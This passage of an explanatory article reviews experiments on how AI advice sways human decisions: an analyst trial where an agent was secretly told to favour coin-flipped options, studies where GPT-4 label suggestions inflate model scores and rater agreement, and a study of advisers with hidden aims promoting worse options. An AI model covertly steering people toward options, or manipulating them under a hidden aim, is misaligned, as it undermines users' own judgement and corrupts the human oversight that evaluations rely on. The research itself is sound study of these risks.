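| Comparison method | Changes over time in both groups of farms, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

For each participant and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data or hiding results, and to drop the case if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flip.

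Overall, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the expected rate would be 50%, because a coin flip decided which option it favoured. This holds even if most analysts prefer one of the options. Suppose 80% would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent recommended. Then 80% of choices would match the recommendation when the coin flip selected yield per hectare, and 20% would match when it selected the other option, for an average of 50%.

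The main registered measure was the difference between how often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. This difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). It is the same result as the 86%, expressed as the 86% of choices that went with the agent minus the 14% that went against it. On the simplest reading, which assumes that nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, the coin determined 72% of the decisions. Participants would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those happened to match the coin.

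### A weaker effect on the recommendation

A fifth coin flip set which recommendation the agent favoured. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of participants recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. The effect, calculated from unrounded percentages, was 17 points (*p* = 0.069), so it could be due to chance. However, a simple comparison of two groups of 25 people would detect a true effect of that size only about a quarter of the time.

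The four earlier coin flips could also affect the recommendation, because each analytical choice could move the estimate by several points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always predicting the more common recommendation. The 82% needs replication because there were 16 possible combinations of leanings and at most 50 recommendations. Still, a study that randomised only the final advice could have missed much of the agent's influence.

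### Changing a stated position

In most cases, participants had not stated a position that the agent could change. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

In 38 cases, participants had stated a preference before the agent did. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, according to 新智元. Since participants switched 6% of the time without being contradicted, the agent's opposition accounts for the remaining 53 points (after rounding). One participant spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent then argued for different options on two of the decisions, and the participant accepted its advice in a single line.

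Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first may not be enough, given the 60% figure and the heart-sound study, in which people abandoned correct initial verdicts when a trusted AI disagreed. Researchers could test both remedies by assigning them at random and measuring how far the 72-point effect falls.

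### Participants' own accounts

After the task, participants explained their choices without access to the conversation. In these explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent's influence was also hard to detect from confidence ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who had followed the agent on all four analytical decisions averaged 71, and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73.

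Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The trial supports this, but the 15% figure is weaker evidence that participants were unaware of that influence. The survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other, not where their reasons came from, and anyone persuaded by a good argument would repeat it. Some might have given the same argument without the agent, since practitioners know the usual case for each method. Researchers could check this by counting how many people who chose the same option against the agent's advice also gave that argument.

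In an older experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

### How far the trial's result extends

KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. The late registration casts little doubt on the 72-point effect, which is too large to depend on small choices in the analysis. It matters more for borderline results such as the 17-point effect on the recommendation.

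All the evidence comes from one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. People who had studied farm productivity for years might hold firmer views on how to measure it. IT之家's article *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, but a study of 50 people could detect only a large effect of either.

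The agent was also told to argue for one side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An ordinary agent might be more balanced, but it would still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned leanings, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Eleven other people did the task without the agent. Six of them (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they cannot serve as an unassisted baseline, and these figures are not strong evidence that assistance helps. The main result does not depend on such a baseline, because it compares people who received opposite advice.

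### Suggested labels for subjective tasks

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied suggestions in more routine work. Paid raters read short extracts from community conversations and marked the themes in each. The main set had 200 extracts from discussions of health and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five raters judged each extract, and a label counted if at least three applied it.

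One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The researchers also tested suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and repeated part of the experiment on conversations from Boston.

Of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, 40% were applied by a majority of unassisted raters. Among raters who saw the suggestions, the share was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. This difference could alter what a study concludes about a community. Unassisted raters found four extracts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while raters who saw the suggestions as a plain list found 19.

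Raters averaged 54 seconds per extract without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although the researchers had expected suggestions to save time. Assisted raters also had to say how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time.

On the New York extracts, assisted raters reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but their understanding may not have improved. Raters failed the study's test questions 11.6% of the time, with no significant difference between conditions. Almost all earlier raters had agreed on the labels used in these questions, so the questions could not test whether people thought less carefully about ambiguous extracts.

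Unlike the analyst trial, this experiment did not randomise the model's recommendations. Each suggestion was GPT-4's own answer, and some may have alerted raters to a suitable label they would have overlooked among the 20. The shift towards GPT-4's answers therefore combines the influence of seeing a suggestion with the quality of the suggested label. Showing different raters different plausible suggestions for the same extract would help separate these effects.

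### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Suppose unassisted raters judge whether each of 100 replies is offensive, and developers score two models by how often they agree with the majority verdict. Model A agrees on 60 replies and model B on 70. A second group of raters sees A's verdicts before deciding. This group adopts A's verdict on 25 of the 40 replies where A differs from the unassisted majority.

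Model A now scores 85%, although its answers have not changed. If Model B had agreed with the unassisted raters on 15 of the 25 replies whose labels changed, it loses those 15 and gains the other 10, so its score falls to 65%.

| Labels used for scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| From unassisted raters | 60% | 70% |
| From raters who saw A's verdicts | 85% | 65% |

The assisted labels reverse the ranking of the models. If *s* is a model's score against unassisted labels and *k* is the share of disagreements on which raters adopt its verdict, the inflated score is

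*s* + (1 − *s*) × *k*

as long as raters don't also abandon verdicts on which they and the model would have agreed.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses correct ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama scored 0.44 and 0.79. As with reference answers, the remedy is to use labels from people who never saw the model's output. A random sample of items is enough.

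### Why agreement is not evidence of quality

When a task has no reference answers, researchers often judge the labels by how well raters agree. This makes some sense if raters work separately, because agreement suggests that they understood the labels the same way, but little sense if they all saw the same suggestion. If everyone copied a suggestion chosen by coin flip, agreement would be perfect and the labels would contain no human judgement.

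In the labelling experiment, 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels were applied by all five raters when raters worked unassisted, compared with 38% when the form already had the suggestions highlighted. A project manager who saw only the second figure might attribute the agreement to good training. The two models agreed with each other (an F1 score of 0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted raters, so a second model's support for a label adds little evidence that people would choose it. The models may share an interpretation of the labels that differs from the raters'.

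The analyst trial allows a rough estimate of how much agreement a shared adviser can create. Suppose two analysts work separately and each follows the agent 86% of the time, whichever option it favours. They would agree on 76% of decisions if their agents favour the same option (0.86² + 0.14²), but on 24% if their agents favour opposite options (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). In ordinary use, two copies of one model would usually favour the same option. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

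Disagreement can also be worth keeping. If people from different backgrounds disagree about whether a remark is hateful, an AI suggestion that leads them all to the same answer removes information that developers may need. Agreement is more convincing when raters reach it after seeing different suggestions.

### Good advice and blind deference

A high rate of following the agent's advice does not show that people followed it blindly. The 86% would include both an analyst who checked whether the assumptions of the agent's method for comparing farms fit the data before adopting it and an analyst who accepted the method unread. Both options in the trial were defensible, so someone with no strong preference could reasonably save time by taking the agent's advice on every decision.

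What people know about the adviser also matters. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, by Collins, discusses an experiment in which researchers told workers that an AI was 85% accurate, showed them practice items that seemed to confirm this, and then lowered its accuracy to 58% in the test. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them. Participants in the analyst trial likewise had no reason to suspect that the advice had been chosen by a coin flip.

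When people follow an AI's advice, the result is easier to interpret if one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI. The researchers had designed one option in each decision to be best. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. This shift is evidence of harm, which the analyst trial could not provide. A study of subjective judgements could include some items with a known best option, although people may examine them differently from open questions.

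Where no option is best for everyone, researchers can compare the advice with each person's values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) did this to study which AI advisers people prefer. For eight everyday dilemmas, it built three advisers from each participant's value profile. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. A test of influence could adapt this design to see whether people resist recommendations that conflict with their values. But someone who accepts such a recommendation may have changed their mind for good reasons.

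Researchers could test for deference more directly by keeping the recommendation the same and randomly giving some raters a sound argument for it and others an irrelevant one. Raters who weigh the advice should follow the recommendation more often when the argument is sound. If both groups follow it equally often, the content of the argument probably matters little to them.

Watching people work provides evidence that their final choices don't. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent for a data-science assessment. Those who delegated more to the agent got further, but their solutions were invalid more often. Experts tended to break the problem into parts and check the agent's output closely, so they finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so differences in skill may explain part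 of the pattern. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than they would be at work.
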